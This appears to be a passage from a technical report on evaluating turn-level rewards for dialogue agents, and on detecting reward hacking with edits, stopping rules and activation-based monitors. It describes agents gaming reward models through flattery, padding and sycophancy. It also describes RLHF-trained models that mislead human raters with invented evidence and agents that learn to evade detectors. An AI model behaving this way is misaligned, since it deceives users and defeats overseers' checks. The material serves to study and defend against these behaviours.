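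Without margins of error, it is impossible to say how firmly the human scores rule out a larger gain. GPT-4o's scores for individual dialogues also correlated more strongly with human scores for the final agent (0.87) than for the goal-only agent (0.75). GPT-4o may therefore have ranked the final agent's dialogues well while rating all of them too generously.

All five language model judges preferred the three-reward agent to the goal-only one, by 0.56 to 0.90 points, but people preferred it only slightly. Using a different language model as the judge can expose an agent that exploits biases specific to GPT-4o, but not one that exploits biases the models share.

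Changing the weights also makes the benefit look less secure. When Yu and colleagues doubled the weight on the goal reward, the agent scored 7.05, lower than with equal weights (7.81) or the goal reward alone (7.21), even though the doubled weighting lies between those two settings. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be about as large as the effect under study. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the choice of weights has little impact, but in the appendix they write that altering the weights consistently hurts.

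Combining the rewards also increased the points SOTOPIA deducted for revealing secrets. On the full set, the agent with three rewards averaged −0.61 on this measure, compared with −0.09 for the starting policy and −0.06 for the goal-only agent. The agents trained on relationship or knowledge alone averaged −0.03. The three-reward agent may have learned that opening up to a partner helps it reach its goal, and no reward encouraged discretion.

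GPT-4o wrote the dialogues that the starting policy imitated, assigned the turn rewards and judged the final conversations. An agent that learned what GPT-4o rates highly would score well even if people were indifferent to its dialogues. Sotopia-RL surpassed GPT-4o on the hard set, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that it learned more than imitation. But training on GPT-4o's ratings can also produce dialogues that GPT-4o rates higher than its own.

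### SAVOIR's margin over Sotopia-RL

Feng and colleagues report that SAVOIR, which values utterances by simulating how the conversation could continue, scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as partner. This is 7.5% higher than the 6.68 they report for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, which they obtained by rerunning its code on their own hardware. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL, which would reduce SAVOIR's lead to 0.01.

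A rerun under equal conditions is a fair way to compare two methods, but it also shows that the same code can give results half a point apart, about as large as SAVOIR's gain in this setting. In the test of SAVOIR's components, simulation alone raised the score from 6.68 to 6.89, Shapley values alone raised it to 6.96, and the two together raised it to 7.18. This order is plausible, but differences of 0.2 or 0.3 are too small to trust without repeated runs.

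Another comparison in the same table is probably wrong. The table lists a goal score of 7.80 and an overall average of 3.55 for Sotopia-RL on the full set when agents talk to themselves. Yu and colleagues reported those same numbers for the starting policy. They reported a goal score of 8.57 for Sotopia-RL with the starting policy as its partner, which is higher than SAVOIR's 8.43.

Five experts also rated how strategic the agents' replies were in the hard scenarios. SAVOIR averaged 4.06 out of 5 and Sotopia-RL averaged 3.41, which is the best evidence that SAVOIR improved something people can recognise. However, strategic skill is close to what SAVOIR's rewards were designed to promote. A reply can be strategic without being pleasant or honest, and the experts did not score the conversations for either.

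GPT-4o also judged SAVOIR, and the first stage of training again used GPT-4o's dialogues. There is some sign that the judge favours its own style, since on the hard scenarios it scored itself above all seven other general-purpose models in Feng and colleagues' comparison, including five reasoning models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because social skill differs from analytical reasoning. Both explanations could be true. Any preference is not overwhelming, because on the full set GPT-4o scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet above itself.

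SAVOIR's advantage also shrinks with a different partner. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it scored 6.64 to Sotopia-RL's 6.54. SAVOIR scored about 11% lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Claude, and 18% lower against Gemini 3 Pro. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to the partners' greater social skill, but an agent that had learned to steer one kind of partner would show a similar decline.

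### Single replies and whole conversations

GELI and LLM-GELI learned from ratings that people gave after talking for half an hour. Outside raters evaluated the trained agents by reading part of someone else's conversation and judging one reply. No one talked with the agents, so they never received a session score of their own.

The CANDOR recordings show how far these two kinds of judgement can differ. Most participants rated their conversation highly, but crowd workers said they would talk again to the person who gave a real human reply only 17% of the time in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Many of those replies were "All right" or "Yeah. Yeah. Okay." They look dull in a transcript beside a friendly paragraph from GELI, but they let the other person keep talking. Someone who got a paragraph back every time might enjoy the half-hour conversation less.

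A reply that rates well in isolation can also become tiresome when the agent repeats it. A rater who sees three warm sentences about the importance of expressing yourself once may like them, but ratings of single replies cannot measure whether a user would still like them at the fortieth turn, or whether the agent would remember what the user said at the fifth. They also cannot reveal strategies that take several turns, such as upsetting users in order to console them.

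Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR were judged on whole dialogues, which is closer to the setting this report covers. But the partners were language models playing characters, and the people who scored some of the dialogues had not taken part in them. Someone reading a dialogue can judge whether a character got a good price for a used dresser, but only a real buyer could report how they felt about the conversation.

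## Testing turn rewards before an agent is trained on them

A developer can test turn rewards before training an agent on them, using only the reward model and some saved or invented conversations. This can reveal a bad reward earlier than evaluating the finished agent would. In Sotopia-RL, the reward model took about five hours to train on four processors, and the agent then took about 24 hours on eight.

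An agent's overall score doesn't show which turns got the wrong reward, and it may not reveal a habit that affects few conversations. Yu and colleagues nevertheless consider direct human checks of turn rewards unnecessary if language models and people both confirm that the trained agent has improved.

### Planting the cause of a rating

No one knows which turns determined the ratings in a collection such as CANDOR. A developer can instead build conversations in which one known turn determines the rating, then check whether the split assigns the reward to that turn.

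Suppose each test conversation has 20 agent turns. The developer replaces one at random with a dismissive remark and lowers the rating from 78 to 63. No other turn affects the rating. The developer must first fit a method such as RRD to other conversations built by the same rule, while a language model can divide each score among the turns directly. Either method succeeds if it gives the dismissive remark the lowest reward.

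A random guess finds the remark 5% of the time and comes within one turn of it 14.5% of the time. If the method finds it in 30 of 100 conversations, its score above chance is

(0.30 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.26,

where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The standard error of the 30% is about 4.6 points, so this method clearly beats guessing. The developer should also check the size of the penalty, since a method could rank the remark lowest but deduct only 3 of the 15 points.

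Similar tests already exist for agents that use software tools. *VERSE* (2026) planted one fault in each of 1,354 records of agents' work. Its diagnostic component flagged the exact step in 36.9% of the records and came within one step in 57.3%. When a fault removed something from the record, the component usually flagged the message just after the gap.

Penalising a neighbouring turn by mistake matters more in conversation. If an agent makes a dismissive remark and then apologises, a split that places the penalty one turn late penalises the apology instead of the remark. Training on these turn rewards would then discourage apologies.

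How a language model reads the record also affects its accuracy. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), models tried to find the step that made a group of agents fail. On one set of failures, they found it 25.5% of the time when reading the record step by step, but 12.5% when reading it all at once. LLM-GELI and Sotopia-RL both show the model the whole dialogue at once. A more recent method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reached 45.5% on one benchmark. These failure records contain a definite mistake, whereas a lukewarm rating may have no single cause.

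The choice of planted turns can make the test too easy. *Attribution Markets* (2026), which studies how to credit actions to planned tasks, warns that a benchmark is nearly circular if its correct answers rest on the same assumptions as the method being tested. LLM-GELI's prompt asks for salient utterances, so planting a blatant insult favors the method. A fairer test would include subtle causes, remarks whose effects appear several turns later, and random variation in the ratings.

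Planting only one cause per conversation also leaves combinations of causes untested. When *VERSE* planted two faults together, 81.0% of previously successful runs failed, more than with either fault alone. In conversation, a question may help only if the agent follows it up, so some tests should plant both the question and the follow-up.

The test needs no human labels if the developer invents the ratings, but it then shows only whether a method can recover the rule used to invent them. Measuring a real effect would require people to rate the conversation with and without the planted turn. If their ratings vary as much as CANDOR's, measuring one turn's effect with a standard error of 3 points takes about 55 ratings of each version.

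Real effects are easier to measure in computer environments, because an experimenter can restart them from a saved point. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses such replays to check step rewards in the household game ALFWorld. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls the lack of standard benchmarks a major obstacle and proposes building them around controlled branching points of this kind. Conversations with people are harder to replay, because a person who restarts from the tenth minute still remembers the first attempt. A simulated listener can be reset, but its reactions may differ from a person's.

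A high score on planted turns does not guarantee better training. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained tool-using agents on tasks where a program checks the result after every turn. Concentrating credit on a few turns worked worse than spreading it evenly, and putting the same credit on random turns instead made almost no difference. But in SOTOPIA, giving every utterance the same credit produced the worst agent. The planted-credit test measures whether a split is correct, but how much a correct split helps seems to depend on the task.

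### Editing a single turn

Edited turns test for particular shortcuts. The developer keeps the conversation history fixed, changes one agent turn, and compares the reward before and after.

| Change to the agent's turn | Expected effect on its reward |
|---|---|
| Add "totally, for sure" | No rise |
| Add a compliment unrelated to the topic | No rise |
| Double the length without adding content | No rise |
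| Repeat an earlier remark in other words | Fall |
| Replace a useful question with "That's nice" | Fall |
| Move the reply to an unrelated conversation | Fall |

The first edit would have been an easy way to check RRD's reward model before its agent began to agree with everything. To test for padding, the developer can also insert whole turns of filler and see whether the summed reward rises.

Small changes in reward matter here because GELI's turn rewards have a standard deviation of only about 0.28 points. A compliment that adds 0.1 points raises the reward by more than a third of that standard deviation, even though 0.1 is small on a 100-point scale, and an agent could collect it at every turn.

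A language model can write the edits, but it may also improve the grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by having the model add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions cancels much of the effect of rewriting itself.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to test four reward models and three language model judges. They edited replies to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The language model judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

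The reward models preferred flattery about as often as people did, but often disagreed with them about individual pairs. If a model and the human majority each independently choose the flattering reply half the time, they disagree on half the pairs. A developer therefore has to compare judgements pair by pair.

The human figure for flattery also shows that developers partly choose what effect to expect. Many people like compliments, and some conversations call for one. *BiasReducer* (2026) handles this by asking a language model to mark flattery, overconfidence or length only when the user's request does not justify it. Developers who want people to confirm the expected effect need about 300 judgements per feature at Bharadwaj and colleagues' scale, but they don't need any for obvious cases, such as a reply moved to an unrelated conversation.

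Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that such biases persist in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They tested flattery only on questions each model could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with the user higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

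To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues expanded correct answers to maths problems from about 171 words to 477. The oldest model gave the long answers higher scores. Several newer ones penalised length so strongly that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers should therefore test for excessive length penalties as well as excessive length rewards.

Fixing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is most likely to shift the pressure towards flattery and confident wording. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation. This did not work for flattery, because agreement with a wrong user looked too much like agreement with a correct one. After any correction, it makes sense to repeat all the edits.

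These two audits scored whole answers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two process reward models on edited solutions, which is closer to testing turn rewards. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length lowered the average reward by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 for a Qwen model but only 0.15 for a Skywork model. A reward can stay stable under superficial changes and still fail to reflect serious errors, so testing requires both kinds of edit.

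Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with the wrong questions, but they report contradictory results. They write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen largely missed it, yet Qwen has the larger average penalty in their summary statistics (0.32 against 0.20).

Edited turns can reveal only the shortcuts the developer thought to test. Since each edit changes one turn, the tests also miss strategies that take several turns.

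### Where equally good splits disagree

Many different splits can match the same session scores, so a developer can look for turns where the splits conflict. To do this, the developer trains several reward models with different random starts, sample sizes or prompts, and keeps those whose errors on held-out session scores are too close to tell apart, as RRD's and GELI's were on CANDOR.

For turn-by-turn training, the useful comparison is between possible replies to the same history. The developer writes, say, eight replies for each history and records which one each reward model ranks highest. In the earlier two-turn example, this would flag the opening, where one split gives the useful question the higher reward and the other gives it to flattery. Comparing the reward for each recorded turn would flag too much, because two exact splits can give a turn very different rewards and still lead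 to the same agent under whole-conversation training.

Flagging these cases requires no human labels. If the developer flags 300 histories and asks three people to choose between the competing replies for each one, the test requires 900 judgements. These judgements can also help decide which split to use, provided the raters consider how the conversation might continue. A rater who judges only the immediate effect might choose flattery too.

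Agreement between splits is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose each language model's score for a turn is

x = v + b + e,

where v is the turn's true value, b is a bias that the models share, and e is an error unique to each model. If the three parts are independent and x has a variance of 1, two models' scores have a correlation of Var(v) + Var(b). Each model's correlation with the true value is √Var(v). The table shows what an agreement of 0.7 could mean.

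| Variance from true value | Variance from shared bias | Agreement between models | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Sotopia-RL reports correlations above 0.7 between language models, which is compatible with all three rows. The models may have learned similar ideas about negotiation from similar text, and they all received the same transcript and instructions.

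Comparing GPT-4o's scores with human scores provides better evidence. Yu and colleagues asked four annotators to score every utterance in 20 dialogues. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. These correlations make the case in the last row of the table very unlikely.

The comparison does not rule out a bias that people share with GPT-4o. The annotators also judged the dialogues as readers and may have overvalued remarks that look impressive in a transcript. The dialogues were ordinary ones, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-4o and people would agree about the unusual replies a trained agent might produce.

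### Searching for replies that score too well

The developer can search for such replies without training a policy. For each of 100 conversation histories, the starting model generates 256 replies, and the developer keeps the reply that the reward model scores highest. People then compare that reply with one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. With three raters per pair, this requires 300 judgements.

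Repeating the test with the best of 4, 16 and 64 replies shows whether over-optimisation begins as selection gets stronger, and brings the total to 1,200 judgements. With 100 pairs at each level, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the test will miss small declines.

This search also finds flaws that an undivided score would have. To look for shortcuts created by splitting the rating, the developer can continue each conversation with a simulated listener and score the result with a reward model trained on whole conversations. People should then judge the replies that earn a high turn reward but do not raise the predicted session score, because either model could be wrong about them.

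Yu and colleagues ran a selection test with Sotopia-RL's turn rewards, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of people. The starting policy generated several candidates for each utterance, and a reward model chose among them. The table compares the resulting goal scores on the hard scenarios with the scores after reinforcement learning on the same kinds of reward.

| Turn reward | Selection only | After training |
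|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Full score for every utterance | 6.79 | 5.61 |
| Full score for one utterance | 7.07 | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 7.20 | 6.74 |
| Each utterance rated for the goal | 6.97 | 7.21 |
| Each utterance rated for three qualities | 6.85 | 7.81 |

Selection did not predict the results of training. Giving every utterance the full score did no apparent harm in selection but made the trained agent much worse. The three-quality reward produced the best agent after training but one of the smallest gains in selection. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since reruns of Sotopia-RL's code have differed by half a point. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that the accuracy of reasoning reward models on labelled examples may not match their performance in selection or reinforcement learning.

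Stronger searches optimise the text directly. Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions to competition problems and searched for 100 extra tokens that would raise their rewards. The average reward from the smallest Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its reward on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack mostly failed on a larger Skywork model, and it lowered the reward from the Qwen model. Each figure is an average over only eight solutions.

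The Qwen model could still be exploited, even though it had resisted the search. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on its rewards, the policy learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Its reward reached 1.0 and its accuracy fell to zero. The search had only added text, so the flawed steps remained and could keep the minimum score low, but the policy could leave them out. A search for exploits in conversation should therefore also try shorter replies, early goodbyes and complete rewrites.

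Researchers can also train a model to find weaknesses in a reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a generator that turns correct reasoning steps into wrong ones and earns a reward when the reward model accepts them. A similar generator for dialogue could write friendly but useless replies. A step in mathematics is either right or wrong, but people would have to judge whether a reply was useless.

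None of these audits and searches tested turn rewards derived from a human's score for a whole session. Only Yu and colleagues' selection test used turn rewards derived from an overall score, and a language model gave that score.

Sampling can also miss replies that the agent could learn during training. A reply that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will almost never appear among 256 candidates, but reinforcement learning can reach it gradually if each small change towards it earns more reward.

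## Detecting reward hacking in a trained dialogue agent

The basic sign of reward hacking is that an agent's summed turn rewards keep rising while users' session scores level off or fall. Choudhury saw this pattern with AgentPRM in a text game, where a program could count successes, but in conversation people have to rate the sessions.

### Three curves to compare

The session scores have to come from new conversations with the agent, because CANDOR's ratings describe conversations between two people. A reward model's predicted ratings may contain the error the agent has learned to exploit. Outsiders who judge single replies, as in GELI's evaluation, cannot notice habits that become tiresome over time.

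The developer also has to add up the turn rewards over complete conversations, because under turn-by-turn training the software reports the average reward per utterance, which can rise while the total falls. In the earlier two-turn example, switching to flattery raised the reward for the opening turn but lowered the total.

A third curve helps to locate the problem. It shows the score from a reward model trained on whole conversations.

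| Summed turn rewards | Undivided model's score | Fresh session scores | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Flat | Flat | Splitting the score |
| Rise | Rise | Flat | Predicting the rating |
| Rise | Rise | Rise | None, or people rate the agent too highly |

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the developer asks everyone who talks with the agent whether they would do so again. If the share who say yes is p₁ for the starting policy and p₂ for the trained agent, each version needs about

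n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The formula assumes that the ratings are independent.

In the 2024 ratings that Lee and colleagues collected, willingness to talk again was 28% for the untrained Llama 2 and 11% for the RRD agent. Detecting a fall that large takes about 80 conversations per version. Detecting a fall from 28% to 23% takes about 1,190 per version, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. If each conversation lasts half an hour, comparing two versions takes about 80 hours of conversation for the larger fall and 1,190 hours for the smaller one.

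A small test that finds no drop in quality is weak evidence that there was none. If both versions scored 28% in 80 conversations each, the true difference could still be up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Averages also miss harm to a small group. If an agent targets the 2% of users who are susceptible, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, 80 conversations would include only one or two of those users.

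Session scores on a 100-point scale can make the test more efficient. With the variance of 245 seen in CANDOR, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 154 conversations per version. Having each person talk with both versions in random order helps further, because generous and harsh raters then affect both equally. If one person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.3, 108 people are enough. If each person instead rates the same version five times, with the same correlation, the test needs 2.2 times as many conversations as it would with one rating per person.

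### Warning signs at every checkpoint

Human ratings are too slow to collect after every few training steps. Between ratings, the developer can have each checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) talk with a simulated listener, and log some measurements that are quick to compute.

| Measurement | Shortcut it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Padding, or early goodbyes | People also talk longer when they enjoy it |
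| Length of replies | Filler within a turn | A fuller reply can be better |
| Repetition | Earning the same small reward again and again | Paraphrases escape a word count |
| Agreement phrases | Agreeing with everything | The user may be right |
| Variety across conversations | One stock reply for every situation | A consistent tone also reduces variety |
| KL divergence | Large drift from the starting policy | A harmful habit may need little drift |
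| Share of reward by kind of turn | Collecting rewards for compliments or offers of help | A useful kind of turn can earn most of the reward |

One measurement is not enough to detect reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO in a setting prone to length bias. Replies grew from 142 tokens to 341, yet their overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 22.8 to 24.1, and GPT-4o preferred them to the starting policy's replies 56% of the time. According to the researchers' training curves, quality peaked early and then declined. The added length was a real warning of this decline, which a comparison with the starting policy alone would have missed.

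Searching for identical words would miss some repetition, because the models trained with PURE learned to repeat themselves in near-synonyms. Using a language model to compare the meanings of sentences would catch some of this, though people also repeat themselves for good reasons, such as to reassure someone.

It is safer to compare the frequency of every word with the starting policy's, and read the replies containing the words that increased most, than to search for a list of agreement phrases. A list would have caught the RRD agent's "totally" only if someone had thought to include it. The comparison would also have caught the goodbyes in Meta's experiment. About 620 replies from each version are enough to detect a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies, and a computer can generate them in minutes.

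The KL divergence is a poor guide to how harmful a change is. If the agent opens 60% of its replies with a compliment instead of 1%, this adds only about 2.1 to the KL divergence per reply. A harmless change of style that adds 0.05 per token adds 5 over a 100-token reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a sycophantic tone can raise the reward with little effect on the KL divergence.

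To measure the share of reward earned by each kind of turn, a developer can use a language model to sort the turns into questions, compliments, offers of help and so on. The developer should look at how much each kind contributed to the increase in reward, because the shares themselves change if someone adds a constant to every turn reward. Suppose the total rises from 30 to 36 points and the part earned by offers of help rises from 3 to 8. These offers account for 5 of the 6 points gained, so the developer should check whether any help followed them.

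The developer can also test the agent's latest replies with the same edits used to test the reward model before training. If removing an unnecessary compliment lowers the reward sharply, the agent is probably relying on it for reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) turns such edits into a detector. To check its accuracy, three experts labelled 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes, and their labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.847). The episodes came from agents in simulated environments, so they don't show how well the edits would work on conversation.

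### Detectors that read a model's activations

Other detectors use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Two replies with the same reward can produce very different activations in the reward model.

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced an early method for detecting reward hacking. Its reward model compresses each reply into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards as much else as possible. The detector groups the trained policy's replies in this representation, measures the distance from each group's centre to the nearest reply by the starting policy, and adds up these distances, weighted by group size. During training, the total rose suddenly when unusual replies appeared.

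Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended this to a test of single replies. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the starting policy's replies in the representation. The squared distance of a new reply s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's replies vary little. If those replies are normally distributed, the developer can flag any reply with a distance so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This test should flag about 1% of an unchanged policy's replies, so a growing share is a warning.

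In plots for four language models, replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lie far from the others, but the plots do not show rates of false alarms or missed hacks. GPT-4 also looked only for familiar problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and wordy or repetitive text. More importantly, Miao and colleagues found that outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model. Before using this test with GELI's reward model, a developer would have to retrain it to compress its input as Miao and colleagues' model does.

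Beigi and colleagues' auditing method trains two models against each other. A "hacker" policy is trained to earn a high reward while evading detection, and an "auditor" learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's activations. Because the hacker is trained with reinforcement learning, its exploits should resemble those of a real training run more closely than handwritten examples do.

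For three kinds of exploit (sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests), the auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine replies and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. The same paper reports an average AUC of 0.82, meaning that the auditor rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine reply 82% of the time. An AUC cannot be lower than the share of exploits caught multiplied by the share of genuine replies passed, which averages 0.88 at these error rates. The two results must therefore come from different test sets, and a developer should plan for the less favourable one.

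Even the lower error rates can mislead when exploits are rare. If 1% of replies are sycophantic, the auditor's rates for sycophancy (6.8% false alarms and 8.6% misses) mean that only about 12% of flagged replies really are. The share of flagged replies is still useful, since the developer can correct it for the known error rates:

true share = (flagged share − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068 − 0.086).

If the auditor flags 12% of replies, the estimated rate of reward hacking is about 6%. That is good enough for following a trend, provided the auditor's error rates stay the same as the agent changes.

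An auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from programming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor trained on familiar exploits might therefore miss a shortcut specific to split session scores. The method also selects its training examples using a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. Session scores don't provide such pairs, so a developer would have to collect them separately.

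*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does not need the original reward model. It trains a new reward model to pick out the trained agent's reply from among the starting policy's replies, so the new model's score reflects what training changed. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, then splits this score into each feature's contribution. The method flags a feature if its contribution on known hacks is positive and at least two standard deviations higher than usual.

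*IR3* claims AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 and a precision above 90%, meaning that fewer than one flagged output in ten is a false alarm. Precision does not count missed hacks, and the method needs some examples of hacking to start. The tests covered wordiness, excessive refusals and an artificial reward. The method's main advantage for dialogue is that it works backwards from the agent's behaviour, so it might detect a habit such as saying "totally" even when the reward model gives no obvious clue.

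In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for reward hacking in the policy's activations. They fine-tuned one version of each language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. They used the classifier to estimate the probability of hacking at each token and averaged the estimates over the reply.

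The monitor was tested on three model families, including versions fine-tuned on data mixtures it had not seen. For versions trained with some hacking data, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with GPT-4o's labels treated as correct. The lowest score came from a Llama model with only 5% hacking data, the case most like the early stage of a hacking problem. During reasoning, the signal was strongest at the start for Llama and towards the end for Qwen, so a monitor that reads only part of a reply could miss it.

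These activation detectors all classify single replies and were not tested on long conversations. They could miss reward hacking that spans several normal-looking turns, such as unsettling a listener and later consoling them. Training an agent to avoid a detector's flags would also make the detector less useful as a check, because the agent might learn to evade it. A developer who uses one detector in the reward needs a second that is kept out of training.

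### When people are convinced but wrong

If the agent learns to mislead the people who rate it, turn rewards and fresh session scores rise together even though the conversations have not improved, so the basic sign of reward hacking disappears.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can cause this. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had gone through RLHF.

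| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the second reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than before, so a lack of effort does not explain the errors.

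When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the main cause. With more time or better tools, the evaluators might have noticed more of the errors. The study covered answers and programs, but the result probably carries over to conversations in which people ask for facts or advice. Its meaning is less clear for a friendly chat with no right answer, where the closest equivalent to misleading someone may be leaving them pleased but worse off.

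The study also gives reason for caution about detectors based on a model's activations. One such method had reached an AUC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. An improved version did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, whose misleading behaviour was unintended. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor could have the same weakness, because it was also trained on deliberately planted hacking.

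The developer can ask people for a second rating after a week or a month, when they know more about how the advice worked out, and should compare how much ratings change for the starting policy and the trained agent. If the starting policy's average falls from 78 to 76 and the trained agent's falls from 82 to 74, the trained agent's advantage was temporary. People who regret a conversation may not answer the second survey, so the developer should also compare response rates. If only half respond, the test needs twice as many conversations to collect the same number of second ratings.

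Factual checks don't depend on how anyone felt. The developer can include questions with known answers in test conversations, and have someone with time and sources check other claims. If the agent says it has booked a ticket, the developer can check the booking system. Wen and colleagues' measure compares how often people accepted each version's answers to questions that both versions of the agent got wrong. A rise means that the agent has become more persuasive when it is wrong.

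A third check is whether the agent gives in to a mistaken user. In Beigi and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B with PPO raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether models keep correct answers when users disagree. The helpfulness score also rose, from 44.8 to 79.2, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the starting policy's 62% of the time, so the model had improved by overall preference even as it became more sycophantic. About 30 test questions per version would be enough to detect a rise in sycophancy of that size.

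Tests of a dialogue agent should include repeated objections, because a single objection can understate the problem. An agent with a 10% chance of giving in at each objection has a 41% chance of giving in by the fifth. A simulated user can start with a wrong belief and object several times without offering new evidence, sounding more disappointed each time. The developer records the turn at which the agent changes its answer. In other dialogues, the user should object correctly or present good evidence, since otherwise an agent that never changes its mind would get a perfect score.

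Many personal conversations have no correct answer. To test an agent on these, the developer can describe the same quarrel from each person's side in separate conversations. If the agent tells both people they were entirely right, it is agreeing with whoever is speaking.

### Monitoring one training run

The following sequence combines these checks and assumes five comparisons with human raters, spaced over the run. A false-alarm rate of 1% for each comparison keeps the rate for the whole run at or below 5%.

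1. Before training, the developer writes down the stopping rule, chooses a 5-point fall in session score as the smallest that matters, and runs the factual and sycophancy tests on the starting policy.

2. At every checkpoint, the agent holds several hundred conversations with a simulated listener. The developer logs the summed turn rewards, the undivided model's score and the warning signs, and reads some of the replies that earned the most reward. An internal detector can add the share of flagged replies.

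3. At each of the five comparisons, 160 people talk with both the current checkpoint and the best earlier one, in random order, and rate each conversation. Using new ratings for both matters because the earlier checkpoint may have looked best partly by luck. If a warning sign changes sharply, the developer holds the next comparison early.

4. The developer repeats the factual and sycophancy tests at each comparison, even if people are giving higher ratings. In Beigi and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they separated, so good early results are no reason to skip later tests.

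5. Training stops, and the developer returns to the best checkpoint that passed every test, if any of these occurs:
   - The session score is significantly lower than the best earlier checkpoint's.
   - Two comparisons in a row show no significant gain in session score, although the turn rewards have continued to rise.
   - The agent makes significantly more false claims, or gives in to mistaken users significantly more often, than the starting policy did.

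6. Before release, people who took no part in the earlier comparisons rate the chosen checkpoint and the starting policy, immediately and again some weeks later. If the advantage disappears in the later ratings, the developer tests an earlier checkpoint in the same way.

The second stopping condition will sometimes end a run that is still improving slowly. If the true gain is 5 points each time, one comparison misses it 20% of the time, so two in a row both miss it only 4% of the time. Smaller gains are easier to miss, but training longer to get them gives the agent more time to learn a shortcut.

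Together, all five comparisons would require 1,600 conversations (about 800 hours of talk), almost as many as CANDOR contains. Shorter conversations would cost less but could miss problems that build up slowly. A developer who can afford only one comparison should save it for the checkpoint they intend to release and rely on the cheaper tests until then.
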